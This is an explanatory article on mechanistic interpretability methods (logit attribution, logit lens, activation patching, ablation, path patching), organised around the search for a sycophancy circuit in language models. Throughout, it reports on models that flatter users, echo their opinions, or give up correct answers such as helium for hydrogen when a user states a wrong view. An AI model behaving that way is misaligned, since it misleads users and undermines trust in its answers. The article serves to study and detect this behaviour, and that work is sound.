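# Circuit discovery in language models and the search for a sycophancy circuit

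## What is a circuit, and what is sycophancy?

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its output. A researcher picks one behaviour of a language model and tries to find the parts of the model, and the connections between them, that produce it. Sycophancy covers a range of such behaviours, in which a model agrees with, flatters or gives way to its user more than the facts warrant. From 2024 to 2026, several research groups looked inside language models for the cause of sycophancy.

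Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They ask a model a four-choice science question, and it correctly answers (D), helium. They then ask again, adding a sentence in which the user says "I believe the answer is (B)". The model now answers (B), hydrogen, although the user has offered no argument for it. As a check, they also ask the question without any opinion but with the two labels swapped, so that helium becomes (B). The model again answers (B), this time correctly, so a change of letter alone is not a sign of sycophancy.

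The text of an answer does not reveal whether it rests on the user's opinion. If researchers knew which parts of a model switch its answer from "helium" to "hydrogen", they could monitor those parts and flag such answers. They could also try to repair those parts and leave the rest of the model alone. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

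### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Chen and colleagues end each prompt with an unfinished reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token should be the letter of an option. The whole behaviour is then a single prediction, which the model makes at the last token position of the prompt.

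Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From there on it keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts: a set of attention heads and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Let e be the starting vector at some position, and let aₖ and mₖ be what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add there. After n layers the residual stream at that position is

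x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each part reads the stream. Barez and colleagues note that, for any one input, most of that step amounts to multiplying by a constant. A part cannot delete what an earlier part wrote, but it can add a vector that cancels it.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. From the residual stream, the model computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. Each position's score is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. A softmax then turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much the head copies from each position.

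Separate matrices determine what the head writes. The head uses them to compute a value vector at each position, average these vectors according to the attention weights, and map the average back into the residual stream. In the helium example, a head at the last position might put nearly all its weight on the letter that the user named. This alone would not make the head a cause of the wrong answer, because the information it copies from that position might not affect the choice.

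The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. It maps the vector to a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to the original length. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads roughly serve to move and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored direction for each token in its vocabulary to give that token a score, called its logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Much of the work on circuits measures the logit difference, which here is the logit of helium's letter minus the logit of hydrogen's. A logit difference of 2 makes helium about seven times as probable as hydrogen (e² ≈ 7.4), regardless of the other tokens' logits. The difference is negative when the model favors the user's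 opinion.

### Two meanings of "circuit"

In the strict sense, a circuit is the part of a model's graph that produces a particular behaviour. The graph's nodes are the model's parts, and its edges are the flow of information between them. An edge can run from any part to any later one, because the later part's input is a sum that includes the earlier part's output. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models that Chen and colleagues study, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Together with the MLPs, that makes 1,056 nodes and more than half a million possible edges.

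The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in the text and "Marie" appears again, the circuit raises the logit of "Curie". It uses two attention heads in different layers. At each position, the earlier head records which token came just before. The later head uses this record in its keys to find the position that followed the first "Marie", and copies the token there. Neither head could do this alone, so a description of the circuit has to include the connection between them.

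Researchers also use "circuit" more loosely, for a set of important parts, usually attention heads, with no claim about the edges. The main result of Chen and colleagues is a circuit in this looser sense, a small set of heads that carries the user's opinion. Such a set is far easier to find than a traced subgraph and may be enough for a repair, but it doesn't show which later parts use the heads' output.

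Circuits also differ in scope. A capability circuit should reproduce a behaviour across a dataset of prompts, whereas a query-level circuit traces how the model answered one prompt. A query-level circuit for the helium question may not hold for the next question. Both kinds must pass tests, such as whether the circuit still produces the behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off.

### The behaviours that share the name

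Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, set out four types of sycophancy, and later papers still borrow their names:

- Feedback sycophancy: the user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution and mentions liking or disliking it. The comments turn warmer or cooler to match.
- "Are you sure?" sycophancy: the model answers, the user objects without naming an alternative, and the model withdraws a correct answer.
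- Answer sycophancy: the user attaches a guess to a factual question, and the model's accuracy shifts with the guess.
- Mimicry sycophancy: the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the model discusses it under that name, although it can identify the real author when asked.

The assistants of 2023 showed all four. A wrong guess from the user cut LLaMA 2's accuracy by up to 27%, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Models now vary a good deal. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim moves with the user's apparent stance. In ordinary conversation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about zero and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored +28. When prompts were phrased as instructions, all 18 models tested became much more likely to go along with claims they would otherwise resist.

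The helium example shows sycophantic agreement, a type of answer sycophancy in which the model gives up a correct answer to match what the user says. Chen and colleagues apply this definition when selecting their data, keeping only the questions that a model answers correctly when asked alone and wrongly once the user has named the wrong option. Their prompts can therefore be used to study how the switch happens, but not to measure how often it happens.

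How often a model switches to the user's answer is hard to interpret, because a model that rarely switches may have held its own answers more firmly to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the switch into two quantities. The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the one the user will suggest, measured as a logit difference before the user says anything. The push is how much the user's claim shrinks that lead. The answer can flip to the user's option only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose helium leads hydrogen by 3 and the user's remark reduces that lead by 2. The model still answers helium, so an ordinary benchmark counts no sycophancy, even though the odds of hydrogen against helium have risen about sevenfold.

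Some deference is reasonable, because a user's statement is evidence, and a model that ignored all such evidence would be a poor assistant. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a response is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or calibration. The helium case meets all three conditions. But Yao and colleagues found that even base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, give more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. Some of what researchers label sycophantic agreement may therefore be ordinary trust in what the prompt says, not specifically tied to pleasing the user.

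Sycophantic agreement is distinct from several related behaviours. Sycophantic praise can leave every fact in an answer correct, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) finds that praise and agreement are also separable inside the model. In a widely used 2022 test of opinion-matching by Ethan Perez and colleagues, the user gives a short biography and a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks which of two positions the model prefers, so the model has no correct answer to give up.

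"Are you sure?" looks closer to the helium case, except that the user names no alternative, such as "hydrogen", for the model to copy. Chen and colleagues find that different heads are involved in this case. The behavior also develops differently in training. In the 13 checkpoints that Yao and colleagues measured, base models largely kept their answers after a bare objection, while every model with further training dropped them more often than its base did.

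The form of sycophancy furthest from the helium case is social sycophancy, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, define as excessive preservation of the user's face, the self-image a person wants to maintain. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. People on the forum where the question appeared said yes, but GPT-4o answered no and commended the user's intentions. A stricter test presents the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and counts how often the model absolves both. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on recent models and found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash absolved both sides in 82.3% of cases through the developers' interface and in 43% through the consumer website.

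### Benchmarks that disagree

Because of this spread, different tests can rank the same model differently. Gemini is the usual example. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and found Gemini the most sycophantic of three models. ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark for social sycophancy, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites the reversal as a sign that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours.

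That conclusion is probably right, but the Gemini comparison is weak support for it. The two groups tested different versions, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Gemini-1.5-Flash. The SycEval scores also ranged only from 56.71% for ChatGPT-4o to 62.47% for Gemini. About three quarters of the changes that SycEval counted were from a wrong answer to a right one, and these should probably not count as sycophantic agreement.

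Better evidence comes from running several tests on the same models. Syco-bench, a public benchmark with four tests, reports generally weak relationships between them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applies three benchmarks to three families of open models at each stage of training. The table gives their sycophancy scores in per cent, from the base model to the final one.

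| Model | Giving up correct answers (SycEval) | Matching opinions (Perez) | Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

The three final models rank in almost the same order in every column. During training, however, each family became less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to echo opinions and protect the user's feelings. A single underlying tendency that training increased or decreased would not easily produce these opposite changes.

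Even within factual pushback, results may depend on the method. The high base-model scores in the SycEval column seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers when challenged. Both groups tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which Tülu 3 is built. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the answer from the logits. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, and had another language model judge free-form replies. Either difference could explain the gap.

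Of these behaviours, sycophantic agreement on factual questions best suits circuit discovery. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods find the computation behind one specific token and struggle with behaviour that unfolds over many. The choice between helium and hydrogen fits in one token, whereas tactful advice about a quarrel or undeserved praise for a poem runs over a whole reply and has no single logit difference to measure.

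## What does logit attribution show, and what does it miss?

When a user's remark switches a model's answer from helium to hydrogen, the logit for helium's letter minus the logit for hydrogen's falls from positive to negative. Direct logit attribution splits that difference into the amounts each part of the model adds directly. It needs only one run of the unmodified model per prompt, so it is a natural first step in looking for a circuit. It can identify the parts that contribute directly to the answer, but it doesn't measure the effect a part has by changing what later parts do.

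### Splitting a logit difference

The split is possible because the residual stream is a sum. Let x be the final residual stream at the last token position, and let c₁, c₂, … be its terms. Each head gets its own term because the heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add up, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains.

Before scoring the tokens, the model normalises x. In most recent models this means dividing x by ρ, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplying each entry by a learned constant. These constants can be absorbed into the stored direction for each token, which gives an unembedding vector u for that token. The token's logit is then u · x / ρ. Let w be the unembedding vector of helium's letter minus that of hydrogen's. The logit difference is

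w · x / ρ = w · c₁ / ρ + w · c₂ / ρ + w · c₃ / ρ + …

Each term on the right is one part's direct contribution. It is positive if the part pushes towards helium and negative if it pushes towards hydrogen. A part that raises both letters' logits equally contributes nothing, because it does not change their relative probability.

Gao and Gao (2026) use this identity in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a study of how models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the contributions added up to the model's logit difference with an average error of 0.045. This checks only the arithmetic. Because the contributions have to add up, a good match is no evidence that any one part of the model matters as much as its contribution suggests.

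Here is an invented example for the helium question, with the model reduced to four parts:

| Part | Without the opinion | With the opinion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Late head | +2.4 | −2.2 | −4.6 |
| MLP | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Everything else | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Logit difference | +3.0 | −2.5 | −5.5 |

The late head accounts for 84% of the change. We can split its term further by source token, because a head's output is a weighted sum of what it copies from each earlier position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, includes this kind of attribution. Here it might show that most of the −2.2 came from the line with the hydrogen option, but it would not show why the head attended to that line.

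### What the fixed scale leaves out

The formula treats ρ as a constant, but ρ depends on x and therefore on every part. Removing one part would change ρ, and with it the size of every other term. To measure a part's true direct effect, one subtracts its output from the final residual stream, normalises again and compares the new logits with the original ones.

Suppose a part writes a vector that is perpendicular to w but long enough to raise ρ. Its attribution is zero, but if removing it would shrink ρ by a tenth, the difference of +3.0 would become +3.3 and the −2.5 would become −2.8. The part therefore lowers the model's confidence in either answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that work much like this in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and several other models. These neurons write mostly into directions that the unembedding maps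 to nearly zero. They lengthen the residual stream, which scales down the logits, but they rarely change which token the model predicts.

Logit attribution can also credit a part that has no effect. Suppose a part's output is exactly one tenth of x. Attribution assigns it a tenth of the logit difference, but removing it would change nothing, because normalisation would scale what remained back to the same length. *READ* (2026) examines this problem in a video classifier. The component of the readout direction along the residual stream, which causes the false credit, made up 32–44% of the whole.

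The errors can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared attributions with true direct effects for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of text. The attributions were off by 49% of the average effect. When the researchers retrained the model to work without normalisation, the error fell to zero, which confirms that normalisation caused it.

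However, they measured the logit of a single token, and a logit difference may fare better. Let r be the sum of everything that the other parts wrote, and let ρ′ be the scale without the part in question. The error is then

w · r × (1/ρ − 1/ρ′)

It is therefore proportional to the rest of the model's contribution to the quantity being split, and a single logit can be much larger than the difference between two. Attributions may also rank the parts correctly even when their sizes are wrong. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared attributions for individual neurons with direct effects measured by intervention and found that the two differed only in magnitude.

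For sycophantic agreement, the fixed scale is probably a minor problem. Since ρ is always positive, a change in the final scale can make the model more or less confident but cannot turn +3.0 into −2.5, so some part of the model must have written something different. Researchers who need exact shares can use alternatives such as *IG-Lens* (2026), which integrates through the normalisation instead of freezing it, and splits probabilities rather than logits.

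### Direct and indirect effects

More seriously, direct logit attribution misses a part's indirect effect, which passes through later parts that use its output. It estimates only the direct effect, which is how the part's output changes the final scores when the outputs of all later parts stay the same.

In the invented example, the early head scores zero in both runs, but it may have redirected the late head. Suppose the early head copies a vector meaning "the user prefers (B)" from the user's sentence to the last position. The residual stream of a large model has thousands of dimensions, so this vector can easily be long and still perpendicular to w. With the vector in the stream, the late head's query matches the hydrogen option better than the helium option, and the late head copies (B). The early head's influence then appears only in the late head's score of −2.2.

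The table would look the same if the early head did nothing and something else redirected the late head. To tell these cases apart, we have to intervene, for example by patching the early head's output and checking whether the answer changes back. Chen and colleagues did this in real models, and their early "opinion heads" appear to redirect later heads that retrieve the answer.

This distinction matters when choosing which head to remove. Someone who saw only the table might remove the late head because it contributes most to the wrong answer. Counting only direct effects, this would change the logit difference with the opinion from −2.5 to −0.3, so the model would still answer hydrogen. It would also reduce the difference without the opinion from +3.0 to +0.6, because the same head then promotes the correct answer. If the early head carries the opinion, removing it instead might restore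 the correct answer with little other harm.

Gao and Gao found a similar division of labour. Their prompts pair sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model must label a new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers find the examples that match the new sentence and collect their labels. "Copier" heads in the last six layers turn much of this label information into logits. On prompts with twelve examples, the average logit difference in Qwen3-4B was +0.68. Attention in the last six layers directly contributed +0.66, while attention in the nine layers before them, where most of the readers are, directly contributed only +0.14.

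The readers have a large effect, although they look unimportant by that accounting. Gao and Gao took the outputs of twenty readers from a matched prompt that favoured the other label and put them into the original run. This reproduced 60% of the difference between the two prompts. About a third of the readers' effect went straight to the logits. The rest passed through later heads and MLPs, so in the direct accounting it is counted as theirs.

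### Large contributions that do not matter

Attribution can also overstate a part's importance, for example when a later part erases what an earlier one wrote. Both then appear in the sum as large terms with opposite signs, even if neither has much to do with the answer.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a small four-layer model in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* and found that six of the eight heads in its third layer removed about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written. When they hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, most of the erasure stopped, so the later heads were responding to that output.

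They then looked for prompts on which the first head would seem important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head's attribution score suggested that it raised "bottom" above "top". To test this, the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text that gave no reason to prefer "bottom", but its attribution barely changed. The same replacement greatly changed the attribution of the other heads with high scores on these prompts. The first head's output happened to point towards "bottom" whatever the prompt was about.

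This is only one head in one very small model, and it is unclear how common such cases are in larger models. Comparing two matched prompts helps somewhat, because a contribution that is the same on both prompts drops out of the "change" column. An erased signal that varies with the user's opinion would still appear there. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on varied prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside attribution.

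Even where nothing is erased, attributions can poorly predict the effect of removing a part. Gao and Gao predicted from their attributions that removing the seven largest direct contributors in the last layers would lower the logit difference by 0.3 to 0.5. It fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. They count this as weak support for their account.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same readout earlier in the model. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in work on GPT-2. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. Repeating this at each layer gives logits that show what the model would predict if it stopped there. According to Barez and colleagues, early layers tend to give diffuse predictions that later layers narrow towards the final output.

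The lens and direct logit attribution use the same sum. After layer k, the lens gives the logit difference w · xₖ / ρₖ, where xₖ is the sum of everything written to the residual stream so far and ρₖ is the root mean square of xₖ. Apart from the scale ρₖ, which changes between layers, this is a running total of the direct contributions that attribution reports separately.

It therefore has the same limitation. In the invented example, suppose "everything else" writes first, followed by the early head, the late head and the MLP. Ignoring changes in scale, the lens reads +0.1, +0.1, +2.5 and +3.0 after each in turn without the opinion, and +0.1, +0.1, −2.1 and −2.5 with it. The two runs look identical until the late head writes, even though the early head may have brought in the opinion many layers earlier. The lens detects only information that already points along the unembedding vectors of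 output tokens, which Chen and colleagues describe as being in "output-ready form". Studies such as *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) use the lens to find the layer where a sycophantic answer overtakes the correct one, but the opinion may have begun to act before that layer.

The lens also relies on middle layers using the same format as the last one. This is often roughly true because each layer adds to a shared vector, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

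That paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns a linear map and an offset for each layer, which translate the residual stream into the final layer's format. Training adjusts them to bring the translated prediction as close as possible to the model's actual output. This makes earlier layers readable, but if a vector meaning "the user prefers (B)" usually leads to the answer (B), the tuned lens could learn to translate that vector into the answer. The model would then seem to have computed its answer earlier than it did.

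A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, partly accounts for indirect effects. Barez and colleagues describe it as estimating how a small change in a middle layer's residual stream would alter the final residual stream, averaged over many prompts and positions. The method uses this average to translate the middle layer into tokens, so it can reveal a vector that only later parts of the model turn into an answer. But the average may not match what those parts do on a particular prompt, and no readout shows whether the model uses the information on that prompt.

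### Ranking heads by how much they write

Some papers use the name "logit attribution" for a different measurement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares each head's average output under two conditions and ranks heads by the length of the difference vector. It calls this the "write-norm form" of direct logit attribution, although the calculation does not use the unembedding vectors.

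The two measures are related, but they can disagree completely. Let d be the difference in a head's output between two runs. With ρ held fixed, the change in its direct contribution is

w · d / ρ = |w| × |d| × cos θ / ρ

where θ is the angle between d and w. Ranking by size keeps |d| and drops the angle. It sets an upper limit on how much the head's direct contribution can change, but says nothing about whether the change favours helium, favours hydrogen or affects neither. Lengths also do not add up to the logit difference, so a head's length is not its share of anything.

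This could help find the early head in the invented example. If the user's opinion changes that head's output a lot, the head will rank high even though its direct contribution is zero both times. But a head that records an irrelevant difference between the prompts, such as an extra sentence, may rank just as high.

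## How does patching test whether a part matters?

Activation patching replaces one part's output with that part's output from a different prompt and checks whether the answer changes. It measures the part's whole effect, including any effect that passes through later parts. Direct logit attribution leaves out these indirect effects, so in the invented helium example it gave the early head a score of zero even though that head may have redirected the late head.

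### Three runs and a score

The method needs two matched prompts. For sycophancy, the clean prompt is usually the question alone, and the corrupted prompt adds the user's wrong opinion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Clean run: the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores the output of every part.
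2. Corrupted run: the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records the logits.
3. Patched run: the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one part's output with its stored clean value. The model computes everything after that part afresh.

The usual score is the normalised logit difference:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

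Each term is a logit difference, here helium's letter minus hydrogen's. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. In the invented example, the clean value is +3.0 and the corrupted value is −2.5. Suppose that patching the early head at the last position lifts the difference to +1.9. The score is then 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8. Splitting the patched result by direct contribution shows where the change came from:

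| Part | With the opinion | With the opinion, early head patched |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Late head | −2.2 | +1.5 |
| MLP | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Everything else | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Logit difference | −2.5 | +1.9 |

The early head still contributes nothing directly. Its entire effect comes through the late head and the MLP.

Patching scores for different parts need not add up to 1. Patching the late head instead would raise its own term from −2.2 to +2.4, which gives a score of at least 0.84 if the MLP does not offset the change. The two heads' scores then add up to more than 1.6, because both heads lie on the same route to the answer. A score can also be negative, if the clean value makes the answer worse.

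The score becomes unstable when the two prompts produce similar results. If the user's opinion moved the difference only from 3.0 to 2.9, a chance effect of 0.1 would count as full recovery. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this by using only questions on which the opinion flips the answer. If several wrong options can flip it, they choose the one with the strongest effect.

Researchers usually repeat the patched run for many parts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then moving to single heads. With the residual stream, the layer where the score begins to rise matters more than the highest score, because the score is always 1 at the last position after the last layer, where the residual stream alone determines the logits. A full sweep of heads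 and MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B takes more than a thousand runs per pair of prompts, even at a single position, so researchers often use faster gradient-based approximations.

### What to measure

Much of what researchers know about patching comes from studying GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop together, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. They include three "name movers", which copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and two "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

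Zhang and Nanda used this task to compare metrics. On their corrupted prompts, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03. No patch could lower that average much further, so this metric could hardly detect a head that works against the right answer. It missed one of the two negative name movers, while the logit difference detected both.

Probability also exaggerates effects when the model is close to switching answers. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a part that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even cruder, since the whole effect is attributed to whichever part happens to change the answer.

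The logit difference can mislead too, because it can improve when a patch merely damages the model. In the helium example, a patch that scrambled the computation until both letters had equal logits would bring the difference from −2.5 to 0. The patch would score 0.45 despite restoring none of the computation behind the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two answers separately, since a real recovery should raise helium's logit and not only lower hydrogen's.

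### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean values into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the clean behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to find which ones disrupt that behaviour. The two methods can give different results for the same part.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a part C that depends on two earlier parts, A and B. If C is an AND gate, it produces the clean behaviour only when A and B both have their clean values. If C is an OR gate, one clean value is enough.

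| Gate | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | No change: misses both | Breaks the behaviour: finds both |
| OR | Restores the behaviour: finds both | No change: misses both |

Denoising A doesn't restore the AND gate's output because B still has its corrupted value. Noising A doesn't change the OR gate's output because B still has its clean value, which is enough to produce that output.

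For sycophancy, the type of gate depends on which answer we want to explain. If two heads each carry the user's opinion to the last position, and either is enough to switch the answer to hydrogen, they form an OR gate for the sycophantic answer. They form an AND gate for the correct answer, because the model answers helium only if neither head carries the opinion. Denoising one head, by patching its output from the run without an opinion into the run with one, therefore doesn't change the answer. Noising one head, by patching in the opposite direction, does. Chen and colleagues use denoising. A head-by-head sweep in this direction could miss opinion heads that duplicate each other.

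Real heads rarely behave as pure AND or OR gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each part contributes a separate amount. Noising and denoising each find all of an ADDER gate's parts. The paper proposes running both and comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. Otherwise, a weak ADDER connection may pass only one threshold and look like part of an AND or OR gate.

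Denoising shows that a part's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour in an otherwise corrupted run, but not that it is necessary, since another part might have done the same. Noising shows that the clean value is necessary in an otherwise clean run, but not that it would be sufficient by itself.

A part that denoising shows to be "sufficient" may still depend on earlier parts. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but only because its stored value already reflects the head's clean output. Denoising a late part can thus restore the work of many earlier parts, and the sweep may never reveal them.

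Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, patched in both directions to study a behaviour close to sycophantic agreement, in which a misleading passage changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They made a second version of each passage with its key word, such as "Nigeria", anonymised. Putting values from the anonymised version into the persuasive run tested whether certain layers were necessary for the persuasion, and the reverse patch tested whether they were sufficient. A small group of middle layers had large effects in both directions, which is stronger evidence than either test could give alone.

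### Removing a part without a matched prompt

Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another input. Using zero is simplest, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on the ablated part's usual output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

They instead used mean ablation, which replaces an output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Their reference prompts kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names, so the averages preserved grammatical information but not the fact that one name appeared twice.

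Researchers studying sycophancy face the same choice. If every reference prompt contains an opinion, and the letters are evenly spread, the average keeps the fact that the user named a letter but not which one. If no reference prompt contains an opinion, the average keeps neither.

Resampling ablation replaces a part's value with the one it has on another real input. This is the same as noising when that input is the matched corrupted prompt. A randomly chosen input may bring in unrelated content, so researchers average over many of them.

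Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these methods remove different amounts of the signal, and that the amount varies from prompt to prompt. They study pairs of true and false statements. Let a be a neuron's natural value on one statement and a′ its value on the partner. Setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is +1 if the neuron keeps its own value, −1 if it takes its value from the other statement in the pair, and 0 at the midpoint, where the signal is gone. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from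 0 for individual pairs. With resampling, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the value.

An older way of corrupting a run is to add random noise to the vectors for the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing a word with a similar one. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise, they divided it almost evenly between the two names, 26% to 21%, which suggests that the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the heads that steer the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference after a word replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Both papers recommend matched prompts over noise where possible.

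### Self-repair

Removing a part can have a surprisingly small effect because later parts compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they used resampling to ablate one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, and measured the direct contributions of all later layers before and after each ablation.

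In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer that directly contributed 2.0 to the logit would then lower it by only 0.6. This is one reason direct attribution and ablation can disagree about a part even when both measurements are accurate.

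Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-2 Small. When they removed the regular "name movers", "backup name movers" took over. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this. But DeepMind trained its model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Backups are hard to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to recover eight known backups in GPT-2 Small. It first ranked the heads by the effect of removing each alone. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When it instead ranked the heads by how much their importance grew after the three name movers were removed, this rose to 94%.

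Ahmad and colleagues dispute the usual picture of backups that wait for a failure. They argue that many of these parts are counterweights, which already oppose an earlier part in the intact model, in proportion to its signal. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the output falls less than expected. In symbols, a later part's contribution is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" does not depend on the dose and γ is negative for a counterweight. In four models judging statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later units they tested responded reliably to the dose, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between fairly well. Another candidate explanation is the final normalisation, which scales up whatever remains after an ablation, but it accounted for at most 4.5% of the response.

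This evidence is good for indirect object identification, the one task they studied in depth, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. It is still unclear whether counterweights explain most self-repair elsewhere, including in the attention layers whose effect grew in the Chinchilla model.

On either account, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a part doesn't matter. If removing one opinion head leaves the answer at hydrogen, the head may be irrelevant, another head may carry the same opinion, or a later part may have compensated for the removal. Removing several candidates together helps distinguish these cases.

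### Patching a connection

Patching the early head shows that it affects the answer, but not how. It might change the late head's query, or write something that the MLP uses. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests a single connection. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) sets out the procedure as four runs. To test the connection from the early head to the late head's query, a researcher would:

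1. run the clean prompt and store every part's output;
2. do the same for the corrupted prompt;
3. run the corrupted prompt with the early head at its clean value and the other attention heads fixed at their corrupted values, and store the query that the late head now computes;
4. run the corrupted prompt once more, insert only this query, and let everything after the late head respond normally.

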